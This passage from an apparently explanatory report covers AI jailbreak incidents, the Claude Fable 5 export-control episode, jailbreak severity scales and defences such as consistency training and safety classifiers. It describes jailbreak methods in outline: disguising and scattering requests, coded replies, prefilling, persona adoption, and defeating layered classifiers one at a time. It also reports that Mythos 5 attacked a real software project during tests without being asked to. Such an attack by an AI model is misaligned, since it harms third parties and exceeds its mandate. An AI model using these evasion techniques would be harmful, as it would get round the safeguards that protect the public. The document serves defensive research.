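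In other cases the evidence exists but is scattered. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several turns, points out that defenders can detect some of them only by linking separate sessions or branches of a conversation. Microsoft describes attackers who plant information early in an agent's session to bias what it does later, without any single step looking abnormal. Detecting this required analysis of the whole session, which most of the systems Microsoft tested lacked. Linking sessions means keeping and comparing more private conversations, including those of people in distress.

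For these reasons, investigators who find no traces of a search should record "no search found" and note which logs they checked. Even finding a search doesn't establish malice. The suicidal person who tries again with a story leaves the same trail of refusals and rewordings as an attacker, so the trail alone is a poor reason to close the account.

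## Rating how severe a failure is

A developer that knows what caused a failure still has to decide how urgently to respond, because the same weakness may let one jailbreak produce a textbook example and another produce a working cyberattack. In June 2026, a widely used model went offline for almost three weeks because of a dispute over how serious one jailbreak was.

### The Claude Fable 5 episode

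Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. SecurityWeek reported that, soon after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards.

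A separate report from Amazon had larger consequences. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls to both models on 12 June, barring all foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

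On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report.

Anthropic and the administration described the bypass very differently. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. CNAS reports that the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak, and that it acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

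Anthropic mainly argued that weaker models could do the same things. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

This is good evidence that Fable's replies gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the technique was harmless, because the same prompting might have uncovered harder-to-find flaws in other software. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but it was judging its own product. It also gave no details of how it prompted the other models, and a model can find a flaw much more easily when the prompt indicates where to look.

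AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains, and gives this episode as an example. That is compatible with Anthropic's test results, because a jailbreak that produces only harmless replies in one demonstration can still give access to something dangerous.

### Minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks

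Anthropic rates a jailbreak of Fable as minor, narrow harmful or universal, depending on which kinds of blocked request it lets through. The classifiers block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

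A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests in the safety margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones, but doesn't unlock the core harmful behaviours. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. FAR.AI's leaderboard makes this more exact by setting a minimum success rate within a domain. Anthropic considers all the Fable jailbreaks reported by 30 June minor.

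Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare companies. If one company blocks only dangerous requests and another also blocks many harmless ones as a precaution, the second has more rules for people to break. It could have more jailbreaks on record while giving attackers less help.

The categories also measure breadth better than harm. A jailbreak that only gets a model to find one unknown flaw in software is narrow, but it could do enormous damage if that software runs on millions of computers. Anthropic says narrow harmful jailbreaks are typically of low to moderate severity because they limit what the attacker can do.

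### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of a more detailed rating, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Four scores determine the level.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
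| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
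| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The score for capability gain ranges from 0 to 4. If it is 0, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use. Otherwise, the rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. Mitchell (2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

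Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a multiple of danger, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

If each point triples the danger, a jailbreak that scores two points higher than another is nine times as dangerous, whichever axes the points come from. No total on this scale can represent zero danger, so it needs a separate rule for jailbreaks that give no capability gain.

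Raters may raise the calculated level but not lower it. They may raise it if, for example, one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. A narrow jailbreak that exposes one disastrous flaw can therefore still be rated as severe. The rule also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result after scoring, although the company could still give low scores on the axes to begin with.

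### A rating that changes over time

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time of the assessment. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a severe rating. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour in a present-day model gets CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

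This is a reasonable way to measure what an attacker gains, but it means a rating needs a date, and a company shouldn't assume an old rating still holds. A low rating can also become too low if someone later finds that the technique works on harder tasks.

The moving baseline can understate the severity of failures when companies protect their models unequally. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) points out that an attacker can switch to another model when one refuses. If a poorly protected model already helps with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a well-protected model adds little and receives a low score. Each company could then rate its own failure as minor because of the others' failures, even if the industry as a whole had made the attack much easier.

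By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing new, so it would apparently get CJS-0. Anthropic was in a dispute over severity and published a scale that supports its side, so some suspicion is fair. However, CNAS proposed its own criteria on 26 June, while Fable was still offline, and they also treat already-available capabilities as low in severity.

### Rival ways to score a jailbreak

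The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

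The framework scores four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely it is to cause trouble. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. The components closely resemble Anthropic's axes, and the baseline moves in the same way, but the Forum describes some scores more concretely. For example, a jailbreak gets 3 for scope if it works on at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign. It gets 0 for ease of discovery if finding it takes a great deal of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure.

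The Forum treats capability gain as the most important component, and as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Simply adding up the components might not be enough, as a hypothetical comparison shows.

| Component | Powerful, hard-to-find jailbreak | Modest, easier jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | 3 | 1 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 2 |
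| Plain total | 6 | 6 |

The two techniques have equal totals, but the danger from the powerful one could grow faster. If someone publishes it, its discovery score could jump from 0 to 3 in a day, and its deployment score could rise soon afterwards if someone automates it. Publishing the modest technique more widely wouldn't make it more powerful.

CNAS's proposal has similar criteria, called universality, unlocks and diffusion, but adds depth, which is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, throughout a conversation, or during a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The distinction is useful because a single reply may give an attacker one step of an attack, while an agent could attempt the whole attack. CNAS notes that AISI developed a jailbreak for single replies from Fable 5 within hours but took days to extend it to agent tasks.

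0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes a different approach and rates a technique by how much of the industry it affects:

score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)

V is the share of companies whose models a technique breaks, M is the share of models it breaks, R is the share of subjects it transfers to, and F is the fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it breaks seven of ten models from three of five companies, transfers to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity.

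The formula has no term for what an attacker gains, so it can rank techniques misleadingly. Suppose a technique transfers to every subject with perfect fidelity but breaks only one of the ten models, the most capable. It scores 6.65. A technique that breaks the other nine models, from four of the five companies, scores 9.35 even if all nine are too weak to help with a serious attack. 0DIN's score is useful for estimating how many companies need to know about a technique, but not for judging which technique is more dangerous.

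### What the jailbreak scales leave out

Both the CJS scale and the Forum's framework cover only cyber misuse. Rating a jailbreak that unlocks help with a biological weapon requires a different definition of breadth and a different baseline, since there is no public scanner to compare it with. Neither scale accounts for what the jailbroken model can access. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a customer-service chatbot and a model that controls a company's live systems pose entirely different risks, even if the same prompt breaks both. Kumari reports that Microsoft also recommends judging an incident by its consequences rather than by technique alone.

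Resilient Cyber bases this warning on the history of software security. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which inspired the jailbreak scales, rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. Many organisations used that rating alone to decide which flaws to repair first, although it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. A later system, EPSS, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair deadlines based on CVSS with a decision procedure that considers context.

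Ease of weaponization and discoverability are only rough substitutes for such an estimate, because they describe how easily people could use a jailbreak, not how often people do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) notes that risk assessment normally requires identifying a hazard and analysing its frequency and consequences. It criticises the use of a model's success on hacking tests as direct evidence of risk.

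The jailbreak scales have no term for how often failures occur without an attacker. In the invented case of the widow, she asked about heart tablets and got a number with no check on her safety. The number is in public reference books, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring stops at CJS-0, even though the reply could contribute to a death. The Forum stresses that a zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, only that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with it. But a company that used a jailbreak scale to sort every complaint would still give this one the lowest priority.

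The scales don't cover some cyber failures either. Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests without having been jailbroken, so there was no jailbreak technique to score for breadth or discoverability.

### Safety and security ratings in cars

Carmakers have separate standards for dangerous malfunctions and deliberate attacks. ISO 26262, the international standard for malfunctions in cars' electrical and electronic systems, rates a hazard by its severity (how badly it could injure people), exposure (how often a car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous) and controllability (how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm).

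Together, these three ratings give a hazard a class, which sets how strict the engineering must be. The lowest class requires only ordinary quality control, and above it are four levels of safety requirement, from A to D, with D the strictest. For a potentially fatal hazard that people can rarely control, the class falls from D to A as exposure goes from the highest grade to the lowest. The class determines how much work the carmaker must do to keep the chance of a part failing low, but that chance isn't one of the three ratings. In the terms used for language models, h(x) and D(x) help determine how small p(x) needs to be.

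ISO/SAE 21434, the corresponding standard for cybersecurity, rates an attack's impact and feasibility. Impact includes harm to safety, finances, the vehicle's operation and privacy. A carmaker can judge feasibility by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment an attacker needs. The standard doesn't need a rating for how often ordinary driving produces the dangerous situation, because an attacker can create that situation on purpose.

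The jailbreak scales closely resemble this cybersecurity standard, but they use capability gain and breadth instead of impact. They have no equivalent of exposure or controllability, both of which matter for rare high-stakes failures.

### What a scale for rare failures would need

A scale for language models should rate exposure by how many times a situation is expected to occur across the whole service. Copying the car standard's exposure grades wouldn't work well, because they describe how often typical drivers meet a situation. A message rare enough to get one of the lowest grades could still reach a large service thousands of times a year.

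A simple version could estimate

expected serious harms a year = S × p × u

where S is the number of times a year that the situation arises, p is the chance of a bad response, and u is the chance that a bad response leads to serious harm before anyone prevents it. The following figures are invented.

| Failure | S | p | u | Bad responses a year | Serious harms a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
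| Misses a suicide risk behind a routine question | 1,000 | 3.4% | 5% | 34 | 1.7 |
| Tells someone with a mild-looking emergency to wait | 50,000 | 2% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Gives a wrong cooking time | 10 million | 5% | 1 in 10 million | 500,000 | 0.05 |

Of these failures, the cooking error would rank first by number of bad responses, and the missed suicide risk would rank first by the danger of each response. The missed emergency ranks first only when the rating combines both.

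The factor u partly accounts for controllability. It should be high when people can't recognise a mistake, as when chatbots made psychiatric triage errors while stating high confidence. For an agent, it should depend on whether someone reviews an action or can undo it. A rating based only on actual harm would make Mythos 5's attack look safer than it was, because the project's maintainer refused the code but might have accepted it.

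The scale would also have to handle failures that nobody has observed. If a developer tests the suicide-risk situation 100 times and sees no bad responses, the estimated p is zero, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. That bound implies up to 1.5 serious harms a year, almost the same as in the table. After 10,000 independent tests that resembled real use and produced no bad responses, the figure would fall to 0.015. If ratings used the upper bound, a company could lower a rating by collecting evidence, but would not get a lower one just because it had run too few tests to see a failure.

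Averages also cause trouble when a failure is rare but very harmful. A one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people has the same average as one death every year. A developer can notice a pattern of yearly deaths and correct the model, but may have no warning of the large accident before most of the harm is done. A scale for rare failures could adopt Anthropic's rule that a level may go up but not down, and set a minimum level for any failure that could kill many people, however unlikely it seems.

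When an assistant tells someone in danger to wait, the severity rating should compare the outcome with what a careful response would have achieved. Ratings of capability gain use a different baseline, because a jailbreak may be unimportant if an attacker can get the same help from another model. That baseline doesn't suit bad advice to someone in danger, who is no better off if another assistant would have given the same advice.

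## Remedies for adversarial failures

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. A developer can still make attacking the model less worthwhile. Roughly,

attacker's net gain = G × T − C

where C is the cost of finding an attack that works, G is what the attack yields per day, and T is the number of days before the developer blocks it. A remedy can raise C, lower G or shorten T. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to find and earns a criminal $1,000 a day. It pays off if it lasts a month, but not if the developer blocks it within a week. An attacker who needs an answer only once, such as a set of weapon instructions, doesn't care how long the jailbreak lasts. Against him, the developer has to make the search expensive or the answer poor.

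### More safety examples

Training on more harmful requests paired with good refusals lowers the average failure rate. But an attacker looks for the input with the highest p(x), and the new examples may not lower p(x) for that input.

Suppose there are a million ways to phrase a request, and the model complies half the time with 1,000 of them. More training fixes 990 of those. The average failure rate falls from 0.05% to 0.0005%, and someone who picks phrasings at random now needs about 200,000 tries instead of 2,000. But the ten remaining phrasings still work half the time. An attacker who learns from near misses can find one much sooner than by picking at random, and can then reuse it.

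In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on fixed example replies to disguised requests. This cut the success rate of a set of new jailbreaks from 32% to 0%. They then trained a second model to attack the first, rewarding it for drawing out harmful replies, and it succeeded on about 12% of the harmful requests held back for testing.

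### Treating a disguised request like the plain one

Many jailbreaks take a request that the model would refuse and wrap it in a story, a role or a false instruction. Consistency training teaches the model to reply as if the wrapping weren't there. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions on Google's Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, the model answers the plain request, and the developer trains it to give the same answer to the disguised request. The other version works on the model's activations, and tries to minimise

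average of ‖ activations on the disguised request − original model's activations on the plain request ‖²

over every layer and over the tokens that the two requests share at the end.

Both versions made Gemini less susceptible, but matching replies reduced jailbreaks more than matching activations did. Neither version requires anyone to write ideal replies. Old examples can teach a model an outdated policy, or make the model worse if a weaker one wrote them. Consistency training instead generates its targets from the current model.

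The fixed-reply training that Han and colleagues tested on Qwen3-4B was the reply-matching version. They think that models trained this way tend to memorise the surface of the examples. In their alternative, the model writes its own reply to the disguised request at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then scores each token:

δ = ln P_current(token | disguised request, earlier tokens) − ln P_original(token | plain request, earlier tokens)

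If the current model gives a compliant opening word a probability of 0.5 and the frozen copy gives it 0.005, δ is about 4.6, and training makes that word less likely. The corrections therefore apply to mistakes the model is currently making.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks, no defence | Fixed jailbreaks, fixed replies | Fixed jailbreaks, own replies | Trained attacker, fixed replies | Trained attacker, own replies |
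| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 32% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36% | 0% | 1% | near 0% | near 0% |

Without either defence, the trained attacker succeeded on 97% of requests on average.

It is unclear how much better the newer method is, because Han and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the older one. The abstract implies that the attacker broke the older method on 13% of requests on average, but the figure is 87% in the introduction and 5% in the results section. In all three places, the newer method is reported to have blocked about 99%. The test set had only 100 harmful requests, and the attacker trained for a fixed number of rounds, so one trained for longer might do better.

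The older method also damaged gpt-oss-20b more, making it refuse many more harmless requests and cutting its scores on three tests of general ability to single digits. Training on the model's own replies preserved much more of that ability, but it takes more computation because the model has to write new replies throughout training.

Consistency training has worked against other attacks too. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report that matching replies eliminated the extra compliance caused by prefilling in two open models. They also tested an attack that feeds a model harmless-looking facts about a notorious person until it adopts that person's identity. After training only on facts about Hitler, the model stopped adopting the other 43 identities in the test as well.

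Versions that match the model's internal states had worse results. They made the model's replies sound more distressed when a user kept rejecting its answers, and they weakened its refusals of harmful requests.

The method depends on the model responding well to the plain request. A model that already complies with a harmful request would learn to comply more consistently. Gautam and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can reinforce existing misalignment. The method also assumes that the surrounding text is irrelevant. If the training pairs are chosen carelessly, the model could learn to ignore details that should change its answer, such as a bereavement.

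### Reasoning over a written policy

A developer can also write out its safety rules and train the model to work out which ones apply before it answers. In principle, this should help with requests disguised in unfamiliar ways, because a rule against helping to build a bomb applies whether the request is written as a poem, a cipher or a film script.

The evidence from open models is discouraging. gpt-oss-20b reasons this way, but in tests by Han and colleagues, the fixed jailbreaks still succeeded on 36% of requests when the model had no further defence. The trained attacker averaged 97% across three models, so it must have succeeded on at least about 90% of requests to gpt-oss-20b, even if it broke every request on the other two. The tests used the model's low reasoning setting, so longer reasoning might have helped. Shida and colleagues also broke this model easily by combining techniques.

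The disguise probably influences the reasoning too. In an example from the same experiments, a user told Qwen3-8B the wrong answer to an economics question, and the model argued plausibly for it despite consistency training. Similarly, the model could use a false claim about why someone needs dangerous information as a premise in its safety reasoning. Reasoning also makes every reply slower and more expensive, including replies to harmless requests.

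Policy reasoning has worked better against covert actions than against jailbreaks. Apollo Research and OpenAI used it to reduce o3's covert actions, but nobody was trying to jailbreak o3 in those tests.

### Safety classifiers

A developer can retrain a safety classifier without changing the model it protects. Anthropic described its method for training these classifiers in January 2025. The company writes a constitution, a list of rules for what content to allow and block. It allows explanations of school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes requests and replies covering these rules. Software then rewords, translates and disguises them, and the company trains the classifiers on the results. One classifier checks the user's request, and another scores the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

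The two best-known results from that paper come from different systems. An estimated 183 active attackers spent about 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get an early prototype to answer ten questions about weapons. No attack got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it useless as a product.

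The second system cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but it covered only chemical weapons and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It was much more practical than the first system, but the attacks in its test were automated. The paper therefore doesn't show that one system could both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and refuse few ordinary requests.

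Anthropic published a successor in January 2026, after finding two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless to a classifier that read only the reply. Disguises like these made the model's answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The classifiers therefore reduced what attackers gained even when they failed to block an attack.

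The new design judges the reply together with the request. To save money, it first uses a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harm in activations the model has already computed. The probe costs almost nothing to run and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
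| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate request and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one such vulnerability, which took them 30 hours.

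The saving in compute is large and convincing. If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%. The improvement in resistance is less certain. At the older design's rate, attackers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The attackers also differed in skill and faced different questions.

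Anthropic also compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. The older design in the table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so much of the drop came from changes other than the new architecture.

Nobody found an attack that got the final system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. That was also true of the third system in the table during its bounty programme, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

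### What false alarms cost

A false-positive rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but on a billion harmless messages it blocks

1,000,000,000 × 0.0005 = 500,000

of them. At 0.38%, the number would be 3.8 million. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the classifier would have refused, and some of those refusals may have been correct. The actual number of harmless messages blocked could therefore be lower.

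False alarms also affect some people much more than others. A toxicologist might see one every day even if a novelist never does. Anthropic found that refusals increased more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic, and the newer probe flagged more harmless science questions than a separate classifier did.

Anthropic enlarged the safety margin for Claude Fable 5, deliberately accepting more false alarms. A larger margin also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose a classifier blocks any request that scores above 0.5, and a dangerous request scores 0.9. An attacker has to disguise the request well enough to lower its score by 0.4. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.2, the attacker has to lower the score by 0.7, but the classifier now also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.2 and 0.5.

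Requests that Fable's filters block go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get a useful answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged these filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Companies can relax this extra caution as their classifiers improve. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* reports that a later update made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests.

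### Fixing a weakness once someone finds it

A developer that knows about a jailbreak can generate variations on it and train a classifier to catch them. Some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, according to AI Frontiers, which disputes Google's view that such fixes require long-term work across several disciplines.

Anthropic responded to Amazon's report on Fable 5 by training a new classifier in under three weeks. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

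The 99% figure comes from the company itself and applies to one technique the company already knew about. A patch can easily be too narrow. When Kim and colleagues trained a Llama model on some kinds of unfinished request, they saw little protection against other kinds. The developer has to let people attack the patched model again to find out whether the fix covers the underlying weakness.

Patching also depends on someone reporting the problem. Bounty programmes pay for reports, but the sums can be modest for specialist work. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report during its 2025 test and paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of effort. It acknowledges that better incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

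Many researchers who find a jailbreak have nowhere to report it. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks as of August 2026. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the article, sent SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

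Secrecy rules are another problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require participants to sign non-disclosure agreements that can keep a flaw secret even after the company has fixed it. It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Publishing the technique immediately would be worse, since criminals could use it before anyone had a fix.

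Software security researchers have long compromised by giving companies a limited time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 is similar. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. AI Frontiers calls for similar terms for other dangerous subjects and an independent body to receive reports, grade them and notify every affected developer. Barton-Cooper's co-author runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so both have a professional interest in better reporting channels. Their argument is still persuasive, because a jailbreak that works on several models remains useful until every affected company fixes it.

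### Who is asking

A classifier can't distinguish a criminal from a professional who sends the same text. Anthropic gives the example of penetration testing, in which security professionals break into a system with the owner's permission. Whether this work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and on whose authority. Anthropic therefore aims to block it for everyone on Fable 5 until there are better ways to limit it to trustworthy users. With Mythos 5, Anthropic vets the users instead.

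Vetting makes an attacker steal or fake an identity as well as write a good prompt, but it excludes legitimate users who lack the right employer or paperwork. It also does nothing about harm the model causes on its own, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's tests.

Companies can also act against accounts that appear to be searching for a jailbreak. The attackers who tested Anthropic's final classifier system sent about 198,000 queries and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the classifiers had blocked nearly all of those queries, and Anthropic had closed each account after 20 blocks, the search would have required almost 10,000 accounts. A skilled attacker would need far fewer, and one who develops a prompt on an open model may need only one.

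Closing accounts after a single block would punish many innocent people. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.05%, a user who sent 1,000 harmless messages would have about a 39% chance of at least one, but only about a one in 6,000 chance of five or more. A toxicologist whose harmless messages trigger the classifier 1% of the time would average ten false alarms over the same number of messages. Automatically closing accounts after five blocks would therefore spare most ordinary users but probably ban the toxicologist, so a person should review the conversations before the company closes an account.

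### When layers fail together

How much it helps to combine these remedies depends on whether they fail on the same attacks:

P(all layers fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × …

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the combined failure rate is still 10%, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

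Even a small shared weakness can matter more than all the independent ones. If 1% of attacks use a disguise that defeats every layer, the combined failure rate can't be lower than 1%, however many layers the developer adds. That is 100 million times the rate for ten independent layers.

Dung and Mai examined seven approaches to training or designing safe AI and judged that many share weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a system generalises from its safety training in dangerous ways. Their analysis is exploratory and theoretical, and it doesn't cover classifiers or monitoring.

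In Anthropic's measurements, classifiers evidently caught many attacks that safety training missed. On a 10% sample of the attack queries from its 2025 test, a model without safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training reduced that only to 14%. Adding the classifier that reads requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding the one that reads replies cut it to 0.5%.

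In the 2026 system, Anthropic found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although all three had learned from similar examples. This is probably because the probe reads the protected model's activations. That could also give the probe and the model a shared weakness, since a prompt that makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless might defeat both the model's refusal and the probe. A separate classifier that reads the text might still catch the request.

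Layers can also share a flaw in the software that connects them. During the 2025 test, one apparent universal jailbreak succeeded even though the classifier correctly flagged the reply, because an error let through up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Layers that fail independently on a fixed set of attacks may still offer little protection against an attacker who can defeat them one at a time. Suppose there are three layers, and a random change to a prompt has a one-in-100 chance of getting past each. An attacker who can't tell which layer blocked an attempt has to get past all three at once, which takes about a million tries on average. If each layer responds to a different part of the prompt, and the attacker can see which layer blocked an attempt, they can work on one part at a time and get past all three in a total of about 300 tries.

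Developers therefore have a reason to reveal as little as possible about why they blocked a request, but honest users need to know when they are getting a worse answer. Anthropic at first degraded Fable 5's replies without notice when people asked for help training advanced language models. Understanding AI reports that after a backlash, Anthropic began telling those users it was switching them to a weaker model.

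## Remedies for rare high-stakes failures

Someone in crisis isn't trying to get past a safeguard, so making attacks harder doesn't help them. Developers also can't change how often people are in danger. They can, however, reduce the other two terms in the formula for expected harm: p(x), the chance of a bad response, and h(x), the harm it does. They can lower p(x) by finding situations that training barely covers and by making the system detect when a lot is at stake. They can lower h(x) by training the model so that its remaining mistakes do less damage.

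### Writing examples for rare situations

The direct remedy for a gap in training is to write examples that fill it. In the earlier case, a change raises a model's average score by 0.001 but makes it fail on a crisis message that appears once in a million training examples. If experts add 2,000 examples of that message to a training set of a million, the message makes up about 0.2% of the set. The same failure then lowers the average by about 0.002, which outweighs the 0.001 gain, so the change no longer looks like an improvement.

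Experts also have to write the rule that the examples teach. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT detects and responds to distress. ChatGPT's compliance scores on psychosis and emotional reliance rose sharply after OpenAI trained it on those topics, which suggests that targeted training works when the developer has anticipated the situation.

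Targeted examples can also teach a model unintended behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers assemble training data from separate batches, each meant to teach one behaviour, and that models pick up accidental patterns in each batch. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Some feature of the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user. Claude Opus 4.5 could treat a parent's message about accidentally locking their son in his room as an amusing riddle.

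If every crisis example used in training states the danger outright, the model may learn to respond with care to certain phrases and still miss a bereavement mentioned 14 messages earlier. The obvious precaution is to vary where and how the danger appears, and to include similar conversations in which nobody is at risk.

### Searching for failures before users meet them

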